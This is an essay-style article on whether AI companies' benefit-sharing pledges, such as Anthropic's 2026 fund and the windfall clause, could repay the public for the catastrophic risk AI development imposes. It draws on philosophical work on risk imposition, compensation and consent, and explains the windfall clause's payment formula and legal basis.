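# Benefit-sharing and compensation pledges as repayment for imposing AI risk

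## Background: imposed risk, moral remainder and benefit pledges

A benefit-sharing pledge is a company's promise to share part of its gains with people outside the company. Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made such pledges. Some of them have also warned that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Most of the people who would suffer that harm never agreed to the risk. Philosophers call exposing people to a risk without their agreement "risk imposition". Whether the promised money could repay the people exposed to AI risk depends on what, if anything, a company owes to those it endangers, and on what the pledges would deliver.

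Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic has also backed regulation aimed at what it called "the nearest-term high risks", biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes possible, and continues to build more capable models. Its October 2026 pledge to the public, described in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), would put 5% of the company's shares into a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and the board could add more as the company's value rises.

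Anthropic has described the general problem in economic terms. On its page about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the company explained that a deal between two parties can impose costs on a third who has not consented, as when a factory pollutes or a bank takes risks that endanger the financial system. Customers and suppliers can bargain over such costs, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for them. A voluntary share of the proceeds can therefore look like payment for those costs.

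### When a justified act leaves something owing

Even if Anthropic is right to go on building AI, say because a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead, it may still owe something to the people it endangers. The English philosopher Bernard Williams's work gives reasons to think so. He thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), and conflicts of duty were a large part of the untidiness.

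In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. A person who finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true gives one up as false, but an obligation can remain even when she is right to act against it. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to war. Even if he is right to think that he must, his duty to her remains, at least as regret for failing to meet it. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what an agent still owes or should regret after an act that wronged someone, even if the act was justified.

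Williams returned to the subject in "Moral Luck" (1976) with a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and he may look for a way to make amends although nobody blames him. His reason to make amends is weaker than Agamemnon's because he has done nothing wrong, and it depends on an accident that has already happened. A company that has so far only exposed people to danger has caused no such accident, and theories of wrongful risk disagree about what it owes.

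Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, brought the idea into politics under the name "dirty hands". Walzer adapted the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Walzer imagined a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and who believes that torture is always wrong. Bombs hidden in apartment buildings around the capital will go off within a day. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are, and the politician orders him tortured. Walzer thought that the order might be exactly right on utilitarian grounds, but that the politician would still be guilty. In Walzer's view, the sadness a decent soldier feels in a just war is not enough, and the public may expect "more than melancholy" from someone who has committed a moral crime on its behalf.

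Walzer's politician resembles the head of an AI company more closely than the torture example suggests. Walzer observed that politicians take risks for the general good that endanger other people, in a venture that is the politician's own and not always theirs. The same could be said of the head of an AI company, except that the people endangered did not elect that person. But Walzer's politician answers for his actions by acknowledging and bearing his guilt, perhaps with penance, and not by paying money. A more ordinary example better illustrates a moral remainder that takes the form of a debt.

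### Feinberg's cabin

The example comes from Feinberg's (1977) lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. An unexpected blizzard threatens to kill a backpacker in high mountain country. She comes across a cabin that is locked, boarded up for the winter and clearly someone else's. She smashes a window, shelters inside for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was surely justified in doing all of this. Almost everyone would also agree that she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture, and that gratitude and some expression of regret would be appropriate.

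Feinberg inferred from this debt that the hiker had infringed a right of the owner's. Otherwise, she could hardly have a duty to compensate him. She might still give him something out of sympathy or charity, but compensation is given for a loss or wrong and measured by it. Feinberg borrowed a distinction from *Self-Defense and Rights*, a 1977 lecture by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person infringes a right whenever she overrides it, but violates it only if she does so without justification. The hiker's conduct was justified, so she infringed the owner's property rights without violating them.

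Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* considers a similar case, in which a child will die without a drug and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of a neighbor who is out of town. Thomson argued that the rescuers may break the box open but must then offer to pay at least some of the cost. They need not pay all of it, because saving the child is a burden that everyone should share, including the neighbor. On this view, two rescuers who do $300 of damage owe the neighbor $200, which leaves each of the three $100 worse off. Thomson therefore preferred not to call the payment compensation. This reasoning fits a profitable business less well than it fits people who go to some trouble for a stranger, because a business that comes out ahead has no loss of its own to share.

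Some philosophers, known as specificationists, deny that the hiker infringes any right. They hold that the owner's right contains an exception for emergencies, so he never had a claim against a person who would die without shelter. They must then explain the debt in another way. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, accepts that people can infringe rights but denies that an infringement by itself gives the infringer a special duty to pay compensation. In one of Spafford's cases, a computer glitch sends an email in which the account's owner appears to give someone permission to act. The recipient reasonably believes the email, acts on it, and causes the account's owner a serious loss. It seems that the recipient has wronged her, that anyone who wrongs another must pay compensation, and that it would be unfair to make such a careful person pay. These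 three claims cannot all be true, and Spafford rejects the second.

That argument has less force against an AI developer than against the recipient of the email, who had good evidence of consent. A company that has publicly described the danger, and knows that the public has not agreed to it, cannot claim the same innocence. But Spafford also argues that the duty clashes with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off than others through bad luck alone. This second argument does not depend on innocent mistakes. At the least, the fact that a company has infringed a right does not by itself establish that it owes a debt, and a further argument is needed to show why this company should bear this cost.

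### Where AI risk departs from the cabin

The hiker owes one person, whose name she can learn, and she can work out how much she owes from the broken window and the empty larder. An AI developer exposes nearly everyone alive to risk. If the catastrophe never happens, no one will be able to point to a particular loss, and if it does, the victims may be people whom nobody could have identified in advance.

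She also had no way to ask. Thomson thought this important, and compared the neighbor who is out of town with one who answers the telephone and refuses. If the box and the drug matter little to him, Thomson held, the rescuers may go ahead anyway, because his refusal would be indecent. If they are of immense value to him, the rescuers must hold back, even with a child's life at stake. People can answer questions about AI, and some have already said no, and what they stand to lose is of immense value to them.

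That loss could be their lives, and the cabin case is a poor guide here. Thomson explicitly said that the rescuers could not have killed the neighbor to get the drug, since the right not to be killed is much more stringent than any right over a box. Feinberg did discuss a justified killing, in another example borrowed from Thomson. A murderous aggressor drives a tank with a child tied to the front at someone who can escape only by destroying it. Feinberg accepted that the person under attack may fire, and said that they would then have a strong obligation to set things straight "somehow" with the child's parents. The vagueness of "somehow" is apt, because the child, who had the strongest claim, is dead, and whatever her parents receive goes to someone else.

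Thomson also raised the possibility that the neighbor has two rights, a simple right that nobody break into his box and a more stringent one that nobody break into it without paying him back. On this view, rescuers who can pay later override only the simple right, while those who cannot pay violate the stringent one and so should not have broken in. Thomson did not object to the idea of this second right, though she preferred another explanation of why the rescuers must sometimes hold back. If there is such a right, the ability to repay is part of what makes an act permissible, and a risk that no one could ever compensate for is harder to justify from the outset.

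The hiker also differs from an AI developer in two other ways. She leaves after three days and her debt stops growing, while a developer trains one model after another and could stop at any point. She also burned the chairs to stay alive. If she had sold some of them at a profit as well, most people would think she owed the owner more than the cost of new chairs. An AI company may have good purposes, as the hiker did, but its shareholders expect a return from the activity that creates the danger.

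### What a pledge might be for

A promise to share profits could serve three purposes, which are easy to confuse. It could help justify the risk, since imposing it on people who also stand to gain a great deal may be more defensible than if investors got all the gains. It could repay people for the risk, as the hiker pays for the window. Or it could redistribute wealth to make its division fairer, whoever caused the unfairness. One way to tell redistribution from repayment is to imagine that AI were perfectly safe. There would be no risk to repay, but the case for sharing its profits widely might be just as strong.

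The companies present their pledges as a way of sharing wealth and helping workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic gave instability for workers as its example of what the new fund might address. In June 2026, shortly after OpenAI set out goals that included seeing the gains "widely shared", Amodei wrote that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" (Fortune, 2026). In October, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (2026), described companies that call such commitments imperative because of what AI could do to jobs and livelihoods. An older proposal, the windfall clause, is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away a share of profits above a very high threshold. Cullen O'Keefe, who led research on it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented it in 2019 as a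 way to distribute the gains well if humanity avoids the worst risks, so on his account the payments would start after the danger had passed.

None of these statements describes the money as compensation for catastrophic risk, and the outside commentators in the ABC News story did not ask for it on that ground. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but found it too abstract to judge. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of courting public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Treating such a pledge as repayment therefore holds it to a standard that the company did not set for itself. This is fair, because a company can owe a debt without acknowledging it, but a pledge that falls short as repayment does not mean that the company has broken its promise.

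### If nothing is left over

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results alone, would say that the company does right and owes nothing further if building AI has the best expected results of any course open to it. Walzer reports two such arguments from utilitarians, who hold that the results that count are people's welfare. Richard Brandt argued that sound guidelines and calculations will always show either that one course is right or that the choice does not matter, so nobody ever has to do wrong in order to do right. R. M. Hare tried to explain why people feel otherwise. He argued that the simple precepts of a moral upbringing sometimes conflict with the conclusions of more careful thought, which ought to prevail. On this view, the politician who orders the torture is a good man who made a hard decision correctly, and he may even deserve to be honored for it.

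A consequentialist can still want the company to pay, because the money might relieve poverty and firms that expect to pay for the danger they create may take more care. But these reasons depend on the payment's future benefits and support paying whoever would benefit most, whether or not the company endangered them, so they do not make the payment a debt.

Walzer replied that if ordinary people resist utilitarianism, there may be something to learn from their resistance, not merely something to explain. The cabin case strengthens his reply. A hiker who leaves without paying for the broken window, on the ground that a life is worth more than a window, still seems to owe the owner. A consequentialist can find reasons for her to pay, for instance that owners who expect repayment will be more willing to leave food in their cabins. But this seems to get the explanation backwards, since she owes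 the owner because of what she did to him. A determined consequentialist can accept that oddity, so the case does not refute consequentialism, but it does make it harder to deny that there is any moral remainder.

The tests below matter only if some remainder exists. Without one, a pledge can be generous or mean, well aimed or badly aimed, but it cannot fail as repayment. The tests do not assume that building AI is justified. A developer with no justification violates the rights of the people it endangers, and owes them at least as much as a justified developer would, beginning with an end to the conduct. For a pledge that someone puts forward as repayment, the questions come in this order:

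1. Does the payment answer the danger of catastrophe, or a different loss such as lost jobs?
2. Would the money go to the people who are at risk?
3. Can any payment compensate for extinction, which would leave nobody to receive it?
4. Is the amount large enough for the size of the risk and the number of lives?
5. Would people be paid after a disaster, when they need it, as they might be through liability or insurance?
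6. Can anyone force the company to keep its promise?
7. Does paying become a way of buying permission to go on?
8. Can money settle the matter if the company never acknowledges that it owes anything?

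## What is owed for exposing people to risk

A company that endangers people without their agreement could owe them for the exposure itself, for any harm that results, and for giving them no say. These debts are easiest to tell apart when nobody gets hurt. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, the chamber is empty, and she never plays again. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition, because the harm never comes.

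Since the gun did not fire, the shooter owes nothing for an injury. But she exposed her housemate to roughly a one-in-six chance of death without asking. If the gun had wounded the housemate, the shooter would also owe her for medical bills and lost wages. If the housemate had been awake and had agreed to play for a large sum, she would have faced the same danger but could not complain that nobody asked her. Sometimes having no say is the only complaint. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without ever asking her permission, and cures her of a fatal disease, leaves her better off but still makes a decision that belonged to the patient.

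Different people are owed different things at different times. If exposure to risk alone creates a claim, everyone in danger has that claim as soon as the danger begins. Only people who are harmed have a claim for harm, and only after it happens. Everyone affected by the decision to impose the risk can complain about having no say in it, and a company can best address that complaint before the decision is final.

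### Whether exposure is itself a loss

A debt for exposing people to risk would be easiest to explain if being at risk were itself a harm, as Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* Whether risk is a harm matters in law because courts usually award damages only for harm. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite a series of scholars who treat this requirement as a general feature of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. According to Scheuerman's *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, American courts have nevertheless split over suits by people who fear a future injury but have not yet suffered one. Scheuerman sides with the defendants, arguing that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests.

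On Bowen's reconstruction, Finkelstein argues that people want not to be at risk, and that frustrating what people want makes their lives go worse. Stephen Perry replied that people can want almost anything, so someone might prefer the risky situation, and then the exposure would not harm that person. Counting only the wishes of a fully informed person does not obviously help, because someone who knew everything would know, for example, whether a gun was going to fire, and so would face no risk.

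Bowen thinks that Finkelstein's view can withstand both replies, since an informed person might know the odds without knowing the outcome. He objects instead that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. A man who wants snow so that he can ski gains nothing from it if he stays at home. Similarly, the housemate wanted to be safe from the gun because she did not want to be shot, and she was not shot.

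Bowen's other objection concerns how the harms add up. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and each exposure counts as its expected harm, the first victim has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although they received the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk when it comes, but Bowen finds no good reason why it should. Finkelstein's answer would also affect pledges, because a company that had paid people for exposure could ask to deduct that money from what it owed after a disaster.

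John Oberdiek argues that exposing a person to risk harms her by reducing her autonomy, meaning her ability to choose her own course among worthwhile options. He compares risk to a trap laid in someone's path. Even if she never steps there, she has lost the option of stepping there safely. Bowen objects that babies have no such autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly wrong, and that a sleeping housemate loses no option when the gun fails to fire. The trap comparison also fits extinction risk poorly, because extinction would leave no safe option. It better fits the way such a risk makes long-term plans, such as saving for old age, less worthwhile.

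Bowen concludes that the shooter wrongs her housemate without harming her. He suggests that people have a right against coming too close to harm, as well as against harm itself. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, also separates wronging from harming, using the example of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without his noticing. On several plausible accounts, the driver has wronged the pedestrian whether or not she has harmed him. If this is right, a payment for exposure redresses a wrong rather than replacing a loss. Its size could still depend on the odds of harm, because a greater risk can be a greater wrong.

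### A right against risk

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right that others not put them at risk. Bowen notes that Thomson saw the appeal of such a right but denied that it exists in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). David McCarthy defended the right and proposed that our practices of compensation rest on a basic norm that people are liable for imposing risk. Perry and Arthur Ripstein had criticized similar ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law, but Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that these objections fail against McCarthy's version.

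A strict right against risk would forbid almost everything. Every drive to work puts pedestrians in some danger, and no driver can get permission from all of them. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions. The right could apply only above some threshold of risk, or every imposition of risk could infringe the right and create a duty to compensate. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the problem of paralysis is probably fatal to such a right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

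In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) explained why defenders of natural rights have trouble setting a limit on permissible risk. One way to set a limit is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid anything above a fixed value. But defenders of natural rights think it wrong to steal even a penny. Since they recognize no minimum size for a harm that is certain, they have no principled way to choose one for a harm that is only likely.

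The difficulty is less serious for AI than it looks, because a case can clearly lie above a threshold even when no one knows exactly where the threshold is. We can condemn Russian roulette, for example, without first working out which driving risks are acceptable. A developer that compares the danger of its technology to pandemics and nuclear war is describing a risk far greater than that of ordinary driving. The paralysis problem would defend such a company only if it could show that its own contribution to the danger was very small.

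Another answer to paralysis is that people trade risks. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the same freedom. Sven Ove Hansson developed a stricter version in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He began from a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, and allowed exceptions where the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A pedestrian can accept the danger from cars because she also drives, takes the bus or eats food that arrives by truck.

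AI fits this model poorly if one looks only at the risks, because most people do nothing that puts AI developers in comparable danger. People would have to receive benefits in exchange for the risk they bear, so a benefit-sharing pledge could help make the exchange fair. The money would then be part of what justifies the risk, so a company could not also count it as repayment for imposing an unjustified risk. Hansson's condition also covers the whole system, so even generous payments would not satisfy it if one side decided both how much risk to impose and what to give in return.

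### Payment and fear

Nozick set out three ways a society could treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible pays those harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone at risk. He thought a system that paid only the people harmed would be much cheaper to run. But if death cannot be compensated, he thought the next best course might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk of death. This gives some support to interpreting a broad AI pledge as payment for exposure.

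He also gave a reason to forbid some acts even when full compensation is certain. Someone who hears that a neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbor lucky. But if a stranger tells that same person, "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises the same sum, the person will spend the month afraid. A warning that someone may take their car and pay them in full would not cause this fear. When a society allows frightening acts as long as the victims are compensated, the people who were afraid but escaped harm get nothing. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing such acts.

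The argument applies partly to AI, because people who fear an AI catastrophe suffer from that fear now, whether or not the catastrophe happens, and a fund that pays only after a disaster would not compensate them for it. But the argument fails when several developers are at work, because none of them causes a separate part of the fear. Nozick noticed a similar difficulty with many small risks that together frighten people. Fear also cannot be the whole basis of the debt. The shooter wronged the sleeping housemate even though she felt no fear, and if only fear counted, a company could reduce what it owed by keeping the danger secret.

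Nozick's remarks on price bear more directly on the victim's lack of say. He called a payment "full compensation" if it leaves the victim no worse off than before. In a real negotiation, she could have held out for more. If the act is worth $1,000 to the actor and the victim would accept $100, any price between those sums benefits both. An actor who goes ahead without negotiating and then pays $100 keeps the entire $900 gain. Nozick called the price they would have agreed on "market compensation" and thought the only reliable way to discover it was to let them negotiate.

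A share of a company's profits could therefore be a rough substitute for the price the public never had a chance to set. But it would replace only the money people could have gained by bargaining, not their ability to refuse. Nozick allowed compensation afterwards to replace prior agreement only where agreement was impossible or very costly to obtain, and he explicitly excluded cases where the obstacle was that the victim said no. Negotiating separately with everyone on Earth would certainly be costly, but that does not justify substituting compensation for the agreement of people who have already refused.

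### When the odds favor everyone

A developer may owe nothing for exposing people to risk if the gamble is good for each of them. This argument draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one rather than adding them up, so curing many people's mild headaches cannot justify one person's death.

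Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar, look at each person's prospects before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. Aaron James gives the example of a rule that lets ambulances run red lights. The rule slightly raises everyone's risk of a collision, but everyone may need an ambulance one day, so each person can accept it in advance. If AI improves everyone's prospects in the same way, nobody has a good reason to reject it, and there may be no wrong to repay.

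Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives figures that could support such a claim. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that medicine developed by a superintelligent AI could raise this to 1,400. If building the AI carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers to think of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit on *x* would be one-third.

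Bostrom presents this first calculation as only a partial guide. He restricts it to existing people, and his later models allow for delay, safety research and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The argument is still serious, because someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably want to take a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

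To show that the gamble is good for each person, a company needs more than a favorable average:

- **Access to the benefits.** A person who would never receive the new medicine has 40 years to lose and no extra years to gain, so any added risk makes her prospects worse. A pledge could help here, but only if she can rely on it.
- **Honest odds.** The estimate of the danger has to be one that people can check, since a company that profits from going ahead has a reason to choose a low figure.
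- **No safer route to similar benefits.** Yunmeng Cai, another ex ante contractualist, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would achieve much the same good. Beating the alternative of never building AI is therefore not enough if a slower or more careful project would do nearly as well.

Even if a company met all these conditions, it might still owe compensation for harm. Kumar's defense of air travel requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone hurt by falling debris a claim to compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, agrees that compensation is owed but argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why. He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. An airline could pay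 $500,000 to each injured person or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Either plan has an expected cost of $5 million and, before the accident, gives Jeb an expected 50 cents. If the advance payment were a dollar, someone who cared only about expected money would choose it.

Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that the airline had already paid him. Insurance would suit Jeb better than cash, and people who dislike risk have a reason to choose it. Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment could always persuade them to give up the insurance. He is persuasive that a small payment to everybody for exposure does not settle what a company owes to the people it later injures.

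Endörfer prefers ex post contractualism, which gives full weight to the complaint of whoever can be expected to suffer, even if nobody yet knows who that is. Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) also defends this view as a live option. The view would forbid many useful activities unless victims received nearly full compensation, and Endörfer accepts strict limits where compensation is impossible, as with death. However, Endörfer's version applies in full only when it is almost certain that someone will be harmed. It would cover falling debris that will probably take the limbs of ten people out of ten million, but not a one-in-ten risk of extinction, which would most likely kill nobody. In the extinction case, he leaves room for discounting the complaint by its probability. It would be strange if a danger became easier to justify because it threatened everyone together, so this seems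 to be a gap in the theory and not a defense for AI developers.

### Actual and hypothetical consent

Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper says nothing about consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a very long life. That doubt is a guess about public opinion, but his earlier example, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), does not depend on it. A taxi driver asks a family for permission to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the family refuses. If the driver jumped anyway, he could not defend himself by saying that the family should have valued the five minutes more.

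Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A buyer cannot use this to make him sell at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, although the reasons someone would have agreed may still count in favor of the act. Similarly, good odds may help show that building AI is justified, but they do not show that anyone gave permission.

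Contractualists can reply that they never claimed people had consented. Their test is what people could reasonably reject, which depends on reasons. But people can still object that they had no say. Kumar recognizes that people can object to an act's character as well as its effects, for example because it is unfair or threatens their autonomy. Endörfer uses this to explain why nobody may fire a partly loaded gun at a stranger's legs, even if they then pay in full for any injury.

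If every person on Earth had to consent, one refusal would stop the project. Häggström concedes that this would amount to a ban and asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. People who voted against the project would not have given permission, but they would have had a say, as the losing side does in a fair election. A company could therefore do something about this debt without unanimous agreement, by submitting to public decisions about whether and how fast to build. Letting people decide how to spend a charitable fund would not give them a say over the danger.

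### Naming the debt

A reader who wants to know which debt a pledge could settle can work through its terms in this order:

1. Find what triggers the payment. Money that arrives whether or not anyone gets hurt might pay for exposure, while money for harm has to arrive after an injury.
2. Find what sets the amount. The odds and size of the danger point to exposure, and the victim's actual losses point to harm. A share of profits is closer to the price that people might have negotiated.
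3. Find out whether the people at risk can influence the decision to impose it. If they cannot, the debt for having no say remains, however large the payment.
4. Write down the debt, the people who would receive the money, and what the company would still owe if it kept its promise in full.

O'Keefe describes a windfall clause that starts paying after the danger has passed. At best, such a clause could compensate survivors for the risk they had run and give them part of the gain they had no chance to bargain for. Anyone harmed along the way would still have a separate claim, and so would everyone whose consent the company never sought.

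## The windfall clause: a promise of a share in extreme profits

The windfall clause began as an example in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should build AI far more capable than themselves only if everyone benefits, and only in line with widely shared ideals. He thought a firm could follow this principle and still pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, if it shared anything above that with all of humanity.

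Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the idea but did little with it at first, because they were unsure whether directors could legally promise away so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe took up that question as an intern there in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). The law seemed to allow it, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed Bostrom's example into a detailed proposal. OpenAI helped fund the work, and O'Keefe had joined the company by the time of the interview.

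In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) looked for considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. One of them, according to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, is that existential risks involve everyone, so everyone should get a proportional benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly objected to a future in which a few firms keep the windfall, partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk". They also hoped the clause would make firms bear some of the harm they cause the public and compensate the people who suffer it.

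But these are passing remarks in a long report. Its main aims are to support people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality and smooth the economic transition. The payment formula does not depend on how dangerous a company's AI is.

### From profit to payment

A company that signs the clause makes a binding contract with a "distributor", an organization that will spend the money or pass it on. The amount due each year depends on the company's profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the combined output of every country. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a relative measure because a profit that looks enormous today might look modest in a much larger economy. As a rough guide, they counted a profit of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall. A shorter conference version, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), specified that the clause should take effect before any firm has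 a serious prospect of extreme profits.

Like an income tax, their illustrative version charges a higher rate on each successive band of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on the profit within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product is $100 trillion, a firm whose profit equals 2% of it earns $2 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $100 billion. It owes 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20% of the last $1 trillion, which is $200 billion. The total is $209 billion, or 0.209% of gross world product and a little over 10% of the firm's profit.

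Below the windfall level, payments are small. With the same world output, a firm that earned $1 trillion would pay $9 billion, less than 1% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted these early payments partly to give distributors practice while little was at stake. A company that had already paid would also find it harder to deny later that it had made a binding promise. The total payment rises without sudden jumps, so a firm always keeps more by earning more.

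When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% and would have owed nothing. World output has since passed $100 trillion a year, so payments would now start at a profit of more than $100 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has come near that, and neither would owe anything on its latest annual results.

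A lab that belongs to a very profitable group could owe money sooner, because the clause counts the whole group's profit, including profit from advertising or phones. In round numbers, a group that earned $150 billion in a $100 trillion economy would owe 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute the money and sketched several possibilities. A panel of experts could fund the projects that raise human welfare most per dollar. Specialist teams could apply AI to shared goals such as the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty and disease. Or a body called the Windfall Trust could hold the money for every living person, or perhaps every adult, as equal beneficiaries.

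The Windfall Trust would change people's legal position as well as the method of payment. Under the other plans, a person benefits only if experts fund something that helps her. As a beneficiary of a trust, she could hold the trustees to account through the usual legal means. This makes the trust look more like repayment, because a creditor has a claim to the money, unlike someone who receives charity. Under the proposal, the trust might also buy the company or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors. The proposal leaves open how anyone would run a trust with billions of beneficiaries.

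They were also reluctant to spend the whole windfall on cash payments because the charity evaluator GiveWell had found that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. That is a good reason for a donor to prefer malaria prevention, but a debtor normally has to pay the person it owes, even if someone else is more deserving.

None of these plans would let the public decide how a company develops AI. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed who should benefit from advanced AI but largely set aside who should control it. They recommended that any shares a company handed over be non-voting. If a company owes people something for giving them no say, the clause would not repay it.

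### Why directors could lawfully sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a company can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, at least in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Directors of a for-profit company must act in its best interests, but Delaware courts rarely second-guess their business decisions and accept that charitable gifts can help a company by earning goodwill.

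The courts do expect gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the parties disagreed over whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%. The court approved the gift without settling the question. O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders challenged a company's philanthropy, and the courts upheld the gifts in all seven.

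A windfall payment could exceed 10% of income, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at the time of signing, as with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at so small a company, but the options were a reasonable gamble when Facebook granted them. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought that shareholders would have only about three years after signing to sue. They acknowledged that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

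This argument makes it harder to treat the clause as repayment, because directors can sign on the grounds that the company will probably never have to pay much. In one illustration, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, and would then owe about $488 billion a year. Using a 10% annual discount rate, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. Divided among eight billion people, $650 million is about eight cents each.

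*The Windfall Clause* considers how a promise could cost a firm so little and still do the public a lot of good. It suggests that people may worry less about AI once they know the promise exists, and argues that investors discount future bills far more steeply than society should discount a harm such as a lasting concentration of power. Both points could justify the clause as public policy. But a person facing the risk today would still have received a claim that investors would price at about eight cents.

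Signing also becomes harder as the promise becomes more valuable. Once a windfall looks likely, the expected cost of signing rises, and the firm's directors have less reason to agree and a weaker legal defense if they do. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore thought firms would have to sign early.

### Weaknesses the authors conceded

A company might try to escape the clause by moving its profits to a parent or subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed to bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. A company might also sell its AI to an outsider, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose by selling for less than the full value. The authors expected other loopholes to remain and worried that a company rich enough to owe the money might also have the power to defy the courts.

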